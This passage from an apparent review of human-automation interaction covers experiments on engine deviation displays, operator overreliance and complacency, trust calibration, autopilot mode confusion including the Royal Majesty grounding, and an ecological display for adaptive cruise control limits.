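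A deviation bar also leaves out information that a pilot may need for a diagnosis. It shows that the exhaust temperature is 12% too high but not what the temperature is, so pilots had to read the number next to it. This was particularly awkward during engine start, when they have to watch several readings rise. The experimenter, who had seen the faults many times, found it possible to recognize trends from the bars after enough practice. The pilots had years of experience with conventional gauges and at most two days with these bars, so some of their errors may have come from unfamiliarity.

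### Acting on it

Summers also measured the time from the start of a fault to the pilot's first action, such as pulling back a throttle or braking. On average, pilots acted sooner with the new displays, but this varied a lot by fault. In a hot start, they took longest to act with display by exception, although they detected the fault about as quickly as with the other displays. For the two faults in the climb, action times did not differ significantly, but they were longer and more variable with E-MACS. When N1 was low at takeoff, pilots reacted about equally fast with every display, usually because they saw the low setting as they pushed the throttles forward or noticed the aircraft swing.

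A more recent experiment tested action more thoroughly, though in a simulated factory where the main task was scheduling. Six graduate students supervised an automated production system. They decided which parts should move ahead in the queue, how much work to keep in progress, and which operation each machine should perform. The researchers built four interfaces by combining two features, each either present or absent:

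- Direct perception meant graphical displays, all visible at once, that showed such things as actual production against the day's goals. Without it, participants saw text and numbers and had to switch between pages.
- Direct manipulation meant moving parts and changing settings on the screen with a mouse. Without it, participants typed a sequence of keys.

Each student ran 32 simulated ten-hour shifts, eight with each interface. Direct perception mainly affected production, including whether the right number of parts was ready on time. All 36 statistically significant differences on these measures between interfaces with and without direct perception favored having it. Direct manipulation mainly made control actions more efficient, and it also helped students set priorities. The interface with both features did best overall.

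Many of the measures behind those 36 differences came from the same production records, so the differences are not all independent, and six participants is a very small group. The interface without direct perception also left out some higher-level information and could not show everything on one screen. The experiment is good evidence that the direct perception interface as a whole helped, but it can't show how much of the benefit came from the graphics. It also provides little evidence about faults, because the difficulties participants faced were mostly late parts and growing time pressure.

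### Workload and preferences

Abbott had inferred from the detection results and the pilots' ratings that E-MACS would probably reduce workload. Summers asked pilots to rate their workload after each trial and found no difference between the displays in the ratings, the accuracy of the flying or the number of control movements. The average rating in each condition was between 2.0 and 3.4 on a ten-point scale, so there was not much room for a display to lower it. The extra detections came without a visible decline in the flying, but the trials don't establish what would happen in a much busier cockpit.

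The pilots in the two studies had very different opinions of E-MACS. Abbott's 16 pilots strongly preferred it to the traditional display, and their preference grew after the test in which they saw each display for only a few seconds. Of Summers's 12 pilots, seven chose display by exception as the easiest to use overall, four chose the conventional display, and only one chose E-MACS. Eight of the 12 still said E-MACS made it easy to detect faults once a reading was more than 10% off. Summers's pilots complained mainly about the grouping and the clutter, and eight said the amber and red lines marking the ranges made the display too busy.

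Display by exception avoided the clutter, but four pilots disliked being out of the monitoring loop. Three objected that they could not see a trend until it reached 10%, and two that they could not compare the faulty engine with the healthy ones. Summers had originally intended to let pilots call up the hidden readings, but they could not do so in the experiment, and three asked for that option. It would probably address some of the objections, but not the pilots' discomfort with leaving the monitoring to a computer.

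About a third of the pilots preferred to do their own monitoring. One reason they gave was that automated monitoring slows them down in recognizing and responding to a problem. Summers pointed out that the measured times contradicted this.

Pilots were less interested in the new thrust scale. Seven of the 12 thought the conventional N1 scale was the most accurate for setting power, and none of the results showed a clear advantage to displaying thrust as a percentage. The simulated MD-11 already had electronic engine controls that adjusted the engines to changing conditions, so there was less need for the new scale than there would have been on an older aircraft.

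### The drawing or the model?

Pilots detected every fault with both E-MACS, which shows a row of bars all the time, and display by exception, which shows almost nothing until there is a problem. Both displays used an engine model, which the conventional display lacked. The improvement in detection may therefore have come from comparing each reading with a prediction rather than from drawing the difference as a shape. E-MACS bars also change color at a threshold, so they work partly as alerts.

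*Engine Monitoring Display Study* (Hornsby, 1992) came closest to separating these possibilities. In this study at Boeing, ten pilots flew a simulated 757 with five versions of its standard engine display. Some versions had written alerts for readings past their limits. Some used an engine model to calculate each reading's expected range, then either drew that range as a green band beside the scale or displayed a message when the reading went outside it, such as "MONITOR L EGT" for the left engine's exhaust temperature. None of the alerts made a sound. The pilots pressed a switch when they noticed a problem, then named the reading, the engine, and whether the value was high or low.

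| Display | Average time to detect an engine fault | Faults correctly identified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 18.6 seconds | 92% |
| Standard with alert messages | about 14 seconds | 98% |
| Green bands | 12.2 seconds | 92% |
| Alert and "monitor" messages | 7.8 seconds | 82% |
| Green bands with alert and "monitor" messages | 6.7 seconds | 80% |

The times in the table are not directly comparable, as Hornsby acknowledged. They are all measured from the start of the fault, but the last three displays changed color as soon as a reading left its expected range, while the first two did so only when it passed a fixed limit. Pilots using the green bands alone therefore had an earlier color change to respond to, whether or not they looked at the bands.

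Comparisons between displays that changed color at the same point are more informative. Adding alert messages to the standard display cut the average detection time by about five seconds. Adding both kinds of message to the green bands cut it from 12.2 to 6.7 seconds. Adding the bands to a display that already had the messages cut it by only about one second. Hornsby concluded that the messages sped up detection and that drawing the expected range did not, but none of these comparisons was statistically significant. The pilots also rated both kinds of message as more useful than the bands. Workload ratings were almost the same for all five displays.

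This counts against the green bands more than against deviation bars. With a band, the pilot still has to compare the pointer on each scale with the range next to it, whereas a deviation bar shows the difference directly, in a row with the others. The bands were also small, and showing the expected value does not help much if people can use the display without it. Hornsby found that pilots commonly gave answers like "right EGT increasing," which suggests that they were watching the pointer move and not checking its position against the band.

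Pilots identified faults most accurately with alert messages alone and least accurately on the two displays with "monitor" messages, though these differences were not significant either. An alert usually gave the reading, the engine and the direction of the problem. A "monitor" message often left out the direction, so the pilot had to look back at the scale before the simulator removed the fault, five seconds after the pilot pressed the switch. In both Hornsby's and Summers's studies, the displays that led to the fastest detection did not lead to the best identification.

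### When the model is wrong

The trials of E-MACS also made the engines unrealistically easy to predict. Summers used the same model to simulate the engines and to predict their readings, and separate software altered the simulated engine's output to create the faults. Apart from the faults, the predictions could hardly differ from the readings. Abbott used simpler equations for the predictions, but fitted them to data from the same simulated engine that the pilots then used. Neither experiment shows how well the display would work with real engines, which differ from one another and change as they wear.

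Suppose the model predicts an exhaust temperature of 700 °C, but wear makes a healthy engine run 6% hotter, at 742 °C. Its bar is already more than halfway to the 10% deviation that turns it amber. If the temperature rises another 4% for a harmless reason, to about 772 °C, the bar turns amber, and the modeling error has caused a false alarm. If a fault instead lowers the temperature by 12% from 742 °C, to about 653 °C, the reading is only 7% below the prediction, so the bar stays green and the same error hides the fault.

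The Summers model accounted for weather and altitude but not for wear. Six of the 12 pilots named the validity of the engine model as an issue for certifying display by exception, and three said the same of E-MACS. Summers recommended a model that follows an engine as it ages, either by including the expected effects of aging or by learning from the engine's readings. A model that learns too readily from a slowly failing engine could come to classify the failure as normal.

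Neither Abbott nor Summers reported how often pilots raised an alarm when nothing was wrong. In Summers's trials, eight of every nine flights had a fault, so a pilot who treated every unusual bar as a real problem would nearly always have been right. Real faults are rare on airline flights, so deviation bars could have the same false-alarm problem as other warnings.

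## Do direct displays reduce overreliance on automation?

Pilots in the engine display experiments had no automated system to handle engine faults for them, so they could not over-rely on one. A display can do very well in such a test without reducing overreliance.

To notice a fault, a person has to look at the display while the fault is showing and then recognize that something is wrong. As a rough model,

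chance of noticing = chance of looking in time × chance of recognizing the fault in that look.

Abbott's test fixed when pilots looked at the display, so its results (all 32 failures detected with E-MACS, 18 with the traditional display) measure only whether pilots recognize a failure when they look. Suppose an automated system handles engine faults, and a busy pilot looks in time for only 40% of its failures. At the same recognition rates, the pilot would notice 40% of the failures with E-MACS and about 22% with the traditional display. E-MACS would help, but the pilot would still miss most failures. If E-MACS also made the pilot feel safe looking less often, the improvement would shrink, and it would disappear if the pilot looked in time for only about 22% of failures.

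A test of overreliance therefore needs automation that does the task but sometimes fails without warning, and people with enough other work to be tempted not to check it. Experiments may count omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the automation did not point it out, or commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey found both kinds of error among novices and experts using imperfect decision aids, and in teams as well as individuals. Training and instructions did not prevent these errors, which is a good reason to ask whether a different display would.

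### Moving the automated task to the center

In early experiments on complacency, the manual tasks were in the middle of the screen and the automated task was at the edge, so people may have missed the automation's failures simply because they were looking elsewhere.

Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997), in *Automation-Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, put the automated task in the center. Twelve nonpilots did the same three tasks as in the 1993 experiments, in four 30-minute sessions over two days. For six of them, the automated routine caught a constant 87.5% of malfunctions. For the other six, the rate alternated between 87.5% and 56.25%. In the last 20 minutes of the final session, the experimenters simulated a catastrophic failure by switching off the routine and leaving the rest of the task unchanged.

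As before, people monitored inefficiently when the routine's reliability was constant, but not when it varied. Singh and colleagues concluded that a central location cannot prevent these monitoring failures.

With six people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. It also varied the routine's reliability between groups but not the display's position, so the evidence about position comes from how closely the results resemble earlier ones. But if position had been the main cause, the difference between constant and variable reliability should have largely disappeared.

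*The performance and workload effects of task relocation during automation* describes an experiment in which 11 pilots tracked a target, monitored systems and acquired targets. When automation took over target acquisition, the experimenters moved that task's display close to the systems display, which served a similar function, far from it, or to a neutral position. They expected the close position to improve performance and lower workload, but the results did not confirm this. Automating target acquisition did help pilots track more accurately and respond faster to the systems they were monitoring. These measures do not show whether the pilots noticed when the automation failed.

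### Why being in view isn't enough

A pilot who is busy with a tracking task can take in nothing from a gauge even when it is in the middle of the screen. The gauge's position affects how far the eyes have to travel, but wherever it is, the pilot must still compare the pointer with its limit and decide whether the automation should have acted.

Flashing signals can attract attention from anywhere on a screen. In a two-hour simulation of air traffic control, 64 people watched for possible conflicts between aircraft and for occasional intruding light aircraft. The intruders always had a distinctive shape, and some also had a distinctive color or flashed. Flashing was better than color on every measure. Its advantage held wherever the target appeared and however busy the main task was, while detection of colored targets depended on both location and workload. No automation failed in this experiment,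 so it doesn't show whether flashing reduces overreliance. Flashing can also distract people from everything else, which makes it a poor choice for showing a state that changes often.

Unlike a new position or a flash, a direct display could shorten the look needed to recognize a fault, for example by showing it as a break in a row of bars. A busy person can take short looks more often, and may also see the break from the corner of the eye. The relocation experiments tested neither advantage, because they moved the information without changing its form. Their results count against the idea that putting the automation in front of people is enough. There is still good reason to expect deviation bars to do better, since the experiments didn't test them.

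Changing how tasks are divided between people and automation can also improve monitoring. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, studied automation that gives a task back to the person from time to time. It can decide when to do this using either a model of when people are likely to need it or a measurement of that person's performance. Both methods improved monitoring of the automation, so a display that is difficult to read is probably not the only reason people miss failures.

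Taking a task back from automation can disrupt people's work, and the interface affects how much. In an experiment with a simulated cockpit where the automation worked intermittently, an interface that let people act directly on displayed objects made the change to manual control smoother, as predicted. But it also had some adverse effects on another manual task that people were doing at the same time. An interface that makes one task more engaging can leave people with less attention for their other tasks.

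### Was it overreliance at all?

These experiments treat missed failures as a sign of complacency. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that researchers can't call an operator complacent without comparing the operator's monitoring with an optimal standard. Even an operator who monitors optimally will miss some failures if there are other things to do.

An invented example shows how much the choice of standard matters. In a 30-minute session, an operator loses one point on a manual task each time they look at the automated task, and loses 40 points for each fault that both they and the automation miss. Faults start at random moments and stay visible for ten seconds. An operator who looks every ten seconds catches all of them, and one who looks every 20 seconds catches half.

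| How often the operator looks | Points lost if the automation misses 2 faults | Points lost if it misses 10 faults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every 10 seconds | 180 | 180 |
| Every 20 seconds | 130 | 290 |
| Never | 80 | 400 |

An operator who looks every 20 seconds is monitoring too little if there are ten faults but too much if there are two, because with two the best policy is to ignore the automation entirely. The operator misses half the faults in both cases, so the miss rate alone can't show whether the operator is complacent. In a real control room, a missed fault could do enormous harm, which would favor frequent looks, but someone would still have to estimate that harm.

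The objection has some force against the 1997 experiment. The routine with constant reliability missed 12.5% of malfunctions, while the variable one missed about 28% on average, assuming it spent equal time at each level. People in the variable group had more than twice as many failures to catch, so it made sense for them to look more often. The 1993 experiments are less open to this explanation because they included a group whose automation had constantly low reliability.

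Singh and colleagues also found no evidence that people had sacrificed performance on one task to do better on another. If the people who missed failures had been dividing their attention sensibly, their tracking or fuel management should have been better. Comparing performance across tasks is the right way to look for such a trade-off, but an experiment with 12 people could easily miss a small one.

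Parasuraman and Manzey kept the term "complacency" and explained it through attention, as the result of an interaction between the person, the situation and the automation. This suggests judging operators against how well they detect the same failures when they have no other tasks, which is a more practical standard than perfect monitoring. The drop from that level measures how much the competing tasks reduce detection. Whether the drop was worth accepting is a separate question, on which Moray and Inagaki's demand still seems right.

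Questionnaires are a weaker basis for calling people complacent. Some researchers have asked people to rate 20 statements from 1 to 5 and classed everyone above the group's median as high in complacency. This method puts about half of any group in the high category, however well its members monitor the automation.

### Showing how far to trust the automation this time

An operator deciding whether to rely on automation needs to know how likely it is to be right now, and an average does not provide that. Suppose a decision aid is right 70% of the time, because it is right in 95% of easy cases and 45% of hard ones, and the two are equally common. A pilot working alone is right 60% of the time in both. A pilot who knows only the average should always follow the aid, and will be right 70% of the time. If the pilot can tell the cases apart, following the aid in the easy ones and ignoring it in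 the hard ones gives

0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%.

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested this idea with an aid for detecting and handling ice on an aircraft. The aid was a neural network, a program that learns to classify situations from examples. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a simulator that moved like an aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other half also had a display showing the aid's current confidence in its own performance and how that confidence had changed over time.

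The pilots with the confidence display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. The reversals are the most direct evidence about overreliance, because a pilot who trusts a wrong diagnosis too much will persist with the wrong response. Persisting can be dangerous because ice on the wings and ice on the tail can call for nearly opposite actions.

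Because the participants were flight instructors and the test measured an outcome that matters in flight, this is stronger evidence than a change in ratings of trust. However, it supports showing the automation's confidence, not direct perception displays in general. The benefit also depends on the confidence being accurate. An aid that still showed high confidence during an unfamiliar kind of icing would give pilots a reason to follow it when they should not.

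This kind of updating is also needed outside aviation. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) argue in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* that people who use AI advice have to readjust their trust whenever the system's performance fluctuates or its advice conflicts with other information.

### Checking advice against the situation

Showing operators an automated system's confidence helps them judge how much to trust its advice, but doesn't let them check it. An ecological display might let them check the advice, because it shows the constraints that any good answer has to satisfy. Mulder, Borst and van Paassen (2019), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness Through Ecological Interfaces*, applied the approach to keeping aircraft apart, with examples for pilots and air traffic controllers. They wanted operators to understand the process they control,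 be aware of what is happening in it, and have sufficient means to act.

In an invented case, two aircraft are flying at 480 knots at the same altitude, on paths that cross at a right angle. One is 40 nautical miles from the crossing point and the other is 44. They will pass within 2.8 miles of each other, but the controller has to keep them at least 5 miles apart. An automated adviser recommends slowing the second aircraft to 450 knots.

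The advice would increase the gap to only 4.7 miles, even though it sounds reasonable. A controller with a list of positions and speeds would have to do some trigonometry to discover this. Suppose instead that the display has a speed scale for the second aircraft and shades every speed that leads to a gap of less than 5 miles. The shading would start at about 446 knots, so the controller could see that the recommended 450 was about 4 knots too fast.

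The check works only if the display and the adviser can be wrong independently. Suppose the system places the second aircraft 46 miles from the crossing point when it is really 44. Based on the wrong position, slowing to 450 knots appears to give a gap of 6.2 miles. The adviser recommends that speed and the display leaves it unshaded, so the controller has two reasons to accept a bad instruction, both based on the same error.

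### Can a clear display invite trust it hasn't earned?

Helpful cues can increase overreliance. In one experiment, people searched images while wearing an augmented-reality headset, which adds computer graphics to the wearer's view. Arrows and small maps that showed where to look helped more than an icon that showed what the target looked like. The cues were occasionally wrong, and the most effective cue then led to more automation bias, meaning that people more often followed it without examining the images carefully.

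Relying on a cue that is nearly always right is reasonable, and it may give the best results on average. But the remaining errors are the ones the person was there to catch, so average performance may be the wrong thing to improve for a supervisor whose main job is to step in when the automation fails.

People's opinions of a display offer little protection against overreliance. Users and designers tend to prefer highly realistic displays, with three-dimensional scenes and detailed rendering, even though these often perform worse than simpler ones. In one experiment, adding visual feedback made a task feel easier but narrowed where people looked and led to misunderstandings. An operator who reports that a display is clear and easy to use may still be relying on it too much.

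An arrow gives a conclusion that the person can check only by searching the image again, whereas a deviation bar in E-MACS had the reading itself next to it. But software makes the prediction behind the bar, so a row of flat bars is also a kind of automated advice to a busy pilot that the engines are fine. An experiment on overreliance should therefore include some trials in which the automation fails and the display shows the failure, and others in which the display is wrong but the raw readings are right. If a display does well only in the first kind of trial, people may have shifted their overreliance from the automation to the display.

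## How can the automation's own modes, intentions and limits be shown?

A row of flat deviation bars shows that an engine is healthy, but not whether an automatic throttle is controlling it, what the throttle's target speed is, or when the throttle will cut the power. An operator can read the state of the controlled process correctly and still be wrong about the controller, because two modes can produce the same readings for a long time.

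*Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes an example from the Boeing 747-400. Normally the autopilot holds the cruising altitude and starts the descent by itself at a point the flight computer has calculated. In a mode called VNAV ALT, it holds the same altitude but flies past that point unless the pilot takes an extra step. Before that point the aircraft flies identically in both modes, so the pilot can't tell from the altimeter or the airspeed which one is active.

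Mode confusion means acting on the belief that the automation is in one mode when it is in another, as when a pilot waits for a descent that the current mode will not begin. The pilot may have caused the mode change. On the 747-400, for example, entering a new cruising altitude in the flight computer can activate the VNAV ALT mode. This is an indirect mode change, because the pilot meant to change a number and the mode changed as a side effect. Other indirect changes need no pilot action, as when the autopilot switches from climbing to level flight at the selected altitude.

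Airliners show their modes in a flight mode annunciator, a strip of abbreviations on the main flight display that covers speed, lateral path and vertical path. Pilots select modes on a separate panel, so a pilot who looks only at that panel knows what they selected but not which mode resulted. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000), a presentation of Boeing's research on the subject, lists this separation as a concern, along with modes that change without any input.

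A display can also name the automation's mode correctly without showing why that mode is active. A Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 crashed near Amsterdam in February 2009 after its left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, failed. *Ecological Automation Design, Extending Work Domain Analysis* (Amelink, 2010) quotes the Dutch Safety Board's finding that only one indication referred to the automatic throttle's incorrect mode. It was the word "RETARD," which means that the throttle is reducing the engines to idle for touchdown. The crew had no information about the connection between that altimeter and the throttle, so they could not have worked out why the word was there.

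### What pilots look at and what they notice

Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens published an experiment in 2007 on how pilots use the annunciator. Twenty airline pilots, half of them captains, each flew a one-hour flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a 747-400 simulator while the researchers recorded their eye movements. According to Sarter, the pilots spent 31% of the time looking at the main flight display, 25% at the navigation display and only 2.5% at the mode annunciations. Glances at the annunciator averaged 0.40 seconds, compared with 0.60 seconds for other parts of the same display.

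Three times during the flight, the experimenters made the annunciator show a mode that was wrong for the situation, without changing how the aircraft flew. Each time, 10 to 12 of the 20 pilots looked at the incorrect mode. Only one pilot noticed an error, on one of the three occasions.

The pilots had 60 chances to catch a wrong mode. They looked in 30 to 36 of these cases and recognized the problem in one, or about 3% of the times they looked. At that rate, they would have caught about two of the 60 if they had looked every time. A stronger signal for mode changes, such as a vibration or a light at the edge of the pilot's view, would therefore solve only the smaller part of the problem. The pilots also needed something easier to understand than an abbreviation.

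The experiment may make the pilots look worse than they were. They relied mainly on altitude, airspeed and other readings of what the aircraft was doing, and these were normal. Checking such readings instead of the mode label is sensible when the two agree or when a wrong mode soon affects the flight. It fails in cases like VNAV ALT, where the aircraft behaves normally until it misses its descent.

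Other studies that Sarter reviewed differ on how often pilots look at the annunciator. In a 2006 simulator study by Björklund and colleagues, pilots never looked at it after about 40% of the 418 mode changes across 12 flights. They were no better at checking changes they had made themselves than changes the automation had made. In a NASA study of two-pilot crews flying approaches, at least one pilot was looking at the annunciator for about 12% of the flight. The 2.5% figure therefore doesn't apply to every cockpit, particularly since an experimenter took the second pilot's role in the 2007 study.

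Looking time is also an imperfect measure of awareness. Mumaw and Billman pointed out in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* that people can look at an indication without understanding it, and can know about information they have not looked at directly. The planted modes are more informative than the percentages because they test whether pilots understood what they saw.

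### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On June 10, 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground about ten miles east of Nantucket, on its way from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board. The ship was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million, according to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

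The ship got its position from a GPS receiver. The NTSB found that about 52 minutes after departure, the receiver's antenna cable had separated enough for the receiver to switch to dead reckoning. In this mode, the receiver estimates the ship's position from its last known position, speed and heading, so it can't detect sideways drift caused by wind or current.

The receiver signaled the change with a series of chirps lasting one second in total. Its screen, 3 inches high and 3.5 inches wide, then displayed "DR," for dead reckoning, and "SOL," which meant the receiver had no valid satellite position. The receiver could also trigger an external alarm, but nobody had connected one. All the watch officers testified that they had not seen the two abbreviations during the voyage, although they understood them and had seen them before. The ship sailed on in this mode for more than 30 hours.

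Meanwhile, the ship's autopilot steered along a programmed track, and a map on the radar screen showed the ship on that track. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* explained that the autopilot, the map and the positions that officers plotted by hand on a paper chart all used the same dead-reckoned data, so they agreed with one another. Dead reckoning leaves out drift, so the autopilot could keep the estimated position on the track while the ship moved away from it. A tank display that calculates outflow by assuming there is no leak makes a similar error.

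An error of 17 miles over that time is an average drift of about half a knot, which nobody on board would feel. The ship also carried a Loran-C receiver, which found its position from radio stations on land, but the second officer did not use it to check the GPS. Lookouts reported lights that did not fit the planned route and, later, blue and white water ahead, but he took no action. He falsely told the ship's master that he had seen a buoy, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track." The NTSB attributed the grounding to the officers' overreliance on automation, but also to their training, the design of the equipment and the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course.

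The autopilot also failed to detect the GPS receiver's change of mode. The receiver marked its position data as invalid when it lost the satellite signal, but the autopilot's software did not check for the mark. During the ship's construction, the autopilot's manufacturer had learned that Loran-C would take over if the GPS lost its data, but nobody told the company that the GPS receiver would switch to dead reckoning instead.

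A direct display could have shown what the mode meant for navigation, for example by drawing a circle around the ship on the map to cover the positions it might be in. With satellite data, the circle would be too small to matter. With dead reckoning and an allowance of half a knot for drift, its radius would be half a mile after one hour and 15 miles after 30 hours. Even an officer who had forgotten what the mode's abbreviation meant could see that such an uncertain position was useless for staying in a traffic lane. The half-knot allowance was chosen with hindsight, though, and a designer would have to choose one in advance.

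### Drawing the limits of a cruise control

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set distance behind the car ahead by working the throttle and, within limits, the brakes. *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible* (Seppelt and Lee, 2006) used ecological interface design to show drivers those limits. The simulated cruise control maintained a headway (the gap divided by the driver's own speed) of 1.5 seconds and could brake at no more than 0.28 g, about a third of the car's braking power.

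The display is a single yellow shape, and three variables determine its appearance.

- Headway sets its vertical position, so the shape moves down as the driver gets closer to the car ahead.
- Closing speed, the driver's speed minus the speed of the car ahead, sets its width.
- Closing speed divided by the gap sets its height. This is the inverse of the time to collision, so the shape gets taller as a collision gets nearer.

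When the driver is closing in on the car ahead or matching its speed, the shape is a triangle that points down like a yield sign. When the car ahead is faster, the triangle becomes a trapezoid. The following figures are invented.

| Situation | Gap | Headway | Closing speed | Closing speed ÷ gap | Braking needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both cars travel at 25 m/s | 37.5 m | 1.5 s | 0 | 0 | none |
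| The car ahead slows to 20 m/s | 30 m | 1.2 s | 5 m/s | 0.17 per second | 0.04 g |
| The car ahead slows to 12 m/s and the driver's to 24 m/s | 20 m | 0.8 s | 12 m/s | 0.60 per second | 0.37 g |
| The car ahead pulls away at 18 m/s and the driver's travels at 15 m/s | 18 m | 1.2 s | −3 m/s | below zero | none |

The last column is the deceleration that would just avoid a collision if the car ahead kept its speed. For a closing speed *v* and a gap *d*, it is

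v² / 2d = ½ × v × (v / d).

This is half the triangle's width times its height, so if both scales are linear, the triangle's area represents the braking the situation requires. In the third row, the car needs 0.37 g, more than the cruise control can supply.

A dashed line near the bottom of the display marks a headway of about 1.5 seconds, and two slanting dashed lines mark the cruise control's braking limit of 0.28 g. When the shape extends past the slanting lines in either direction, the cruise control has reached that limit and the driver has to brake. The slanting lines are probably only approximate, since a wide, short triangle and a narrow, tall one can represent the same required braking.

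### How drivers used the display

Seppelt and Lee tested 24 drivers in a simulator, some with the display and some without it. The drivers answered spoken questions about restaurants as they drove, and could turn the cruise control on or off at any time. In heavy traffic, the car ahead sometimes braked at 0.75 g or more, much harder than the cruise control could brake. In rain, the sensor sometimes lost the car ahead for up to about five seconds, and the driver's car sped up toward 55 mph.

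The display did not reduce drivers' overall use of the cruise control, which both groups had on about two-thirds of the time when it was working normally. In heavy traffic, however, drivers with the display braked more often when the cruise control reached its limit. They also braked about equally quickly whether the failure was mild or severe, whereas drivers without the display took longer as the failures got worse. The drivers with the display had no collisions, and the others had five.

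Seppelt and Lee reported that the difference in collisions was statistically significant (p = 0.025). Their test treats the five collisions as independent events, although one driver may have had more than one. Even on that assumption, an exact calculation gives

2 × (½)⁵ = 0.06.

The braking results are better evidence because they come from many more events.

Drivers with the display also seemed more likely to turn the cruise control off before the worst failures. They made eight of the ten interventions in traffic that Seppelt and Lee grouped as proactive. But this was one of eight groups, and the display had no significant overall effect on how drivers intervened (p = 0.61). The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the display helps drivers respond faster at the braking limit than that it helps them decide when to use the automation.

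In the rain, the display had no measurable benefit when the sensor failed. Drivers mostly turned the cruise control off, which left few failures to compare. The display's color faded from yellow to gray as the rain got heavier, and its triangle froze whenever the sensor lost the car ahead. Seppelt and Lee thought the fading had hidden the freezing. A frozen triangle also looks the same as one showing a steady distance, even though the driver's car may be accelerating.

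The yellow shape shows the process, and only the dashed lines show anything about the controller. The shape looks the same whether the cruise control is on or off, so it doesn't show the mode. Drivers with the display also kept a more consistent headway when they drove manually, which suggests that some of the benefit came from seeing headway and closing speed. The instructions did not explain what the dashed lines meant. Testing a version without the lines would have shown how much they added.

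Drivers without the display had no alarm instead, so the results can't show that a continuous display works better than an alarm. Failures were also very common, up to 44 in a 20-minute drive. Seppelt and Lee argued that the display might help more on real roads, where failures are rare and drivers rely on the automation more. It might also help less, because drivers who see a small, steady triangle for months may stop looking at it.

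### Giving the operator and the automation the same constraints

The cruise control display works well because headway and closing speed matter to both the driver and the controller. Amelink made this overlap a design principle in a thesis at Delft University of Technology. In this approach, which Amelink called ecological automation design, the designer first analyzes the constraints of the work separately from the automation, then builds both the automation and the operator's display around them. If the automation and the display use the same description of the problem, the operator has less to translate.

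Amelink's main example is the energy of an aircraft on approach. An aircraft has energy from its height and from its speed. The throttle mainly changes the total, while the elevator, which raises or lowers the nose, mainly exchanges one for the other. Suppose an aircraft should be flying at 70 meters per second but is flying at 65. Measured as height, the missing energy is

(70² − 65²) / (2 × 9.81) = 34 meters.

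If the aircraft is also 34 meters too high, its total energy is correct, and the pilot can lower the nose without adding power. Separate readings would show that the aircraft is slow, and a pilot might add unnecessary power.

Amelink designed a display that adds this energy information to a tunnel-in-the-sky picture of the approach path. In another case study, Amelink analyzed an existing flight control system that manages energy on the same principles. A pilot using this display to supervise such a system could see why the system was moving the throttle or elevator. A preliminary evaluation indicated that the energy information helped pilots fly approaches. Amelink expected the information to change how pilots used the controls, not to improve their performance. The evaluation did not test whether it prevents mode confusion.

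Putting all the automated system's functions into a single abstraction hierarchy also cluttered the analysis and hid the energy principles, so Amelink gave each control problem its own hierarchy. For a system that controls several small drones from a laptop, the problems ranged from keeping a drone in the air, through navigation, to carrying out a joint mission. An operator who wonders why a drone is turning could then look for the cause in the mission without going through the details of its flight controls.

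Shared constraints can't explain everything a controller does. In the Turkish Airlines crash, the missing information was that the automatic throttle depended on the left altimeter. Engineers chose that connection, and no law of flight implies it. On the Royal Majesty, the missing information was also the source of the controller's data. A display of the controller therefore needs to show the sources of its data, especially when one has failed or been replaced.

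Automated planners raise a similar problem with goals. *Human-Automation Collaboration in Dynamic Mission Planning* (Linegang, Stoner and colleagues, 2006) studied the US Navy's development of planners for unmanned vehicles. Experienced operators sometimes questioned the plans these systems produced. An operator might tell the planner to look for threats in a region and assume, without saying so, that the vehicles should stay hidden. The planner might have a built-in goal of saving fuel that the operator never thinks about. A map of the planned route would show what the vehicles will do but not which goal determined that route.

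Linegang and colleagues proposed a map with a blue boundary where an enemy could detect the vehicles and a red boundary where the vehicles could be lost. Operators could also break a boundary down into its causes, such as weather or a vehicle's remaining range. An operator who saw the planner take a long detour around a blue boundary could decide that secrecy mattered less than the planner's settings implied.

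Linegang and colleagues only collected opinions on this design. Experts who knew the new planners were generally positive, while those who knew them less well also criticized some of the underlying ideas. The researchers withheld judgment on those criticisms because their theory predicted that operators would dislike features related to the planner's built-in goals. That may be reasonable for an early prototype, but it means unfavorable opinions could hardly count against the design. An experiment could instead measure whether the display helps operators predict the planner's behavior.

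### When nobody can write down the controller's rules

The braking limit of the cruise control was easy to draw because an engineer had set it at 0.28 g. A learned model has no such preset limit to draw. Its developers adjust many internal values until its outputs fit a set of examples, and they usually can't tell from those values where the model will stop working.

The constraints of the process remain, however. A car under a learned controller still needs the same braking to avoid a collision, and designers can show that requirement on the display, along with any fixed limit that engineers place on the controller's commands. Designers can also show four things about the model itself.

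| What to draw | What the operator can check | When it misleads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs, such as outlines around the vehicles the system has detected | Whether something visible on the road has no outline | The system detects an object but the object has no effect on its decision |
| Planned action, such as the path and braking for the next few seconds | Whether the plan respects the physical constraints | The plan changes suddenly, or it rests on a wrong measurement |
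| Confidence | Whether similar confidence has gone with good results before | Conditions differ from those in which developers tested the confidence |
| Distance from familiar data | Whether the situation is unusual for the model | A familiar situation is difficult, or an unusual one is easy |

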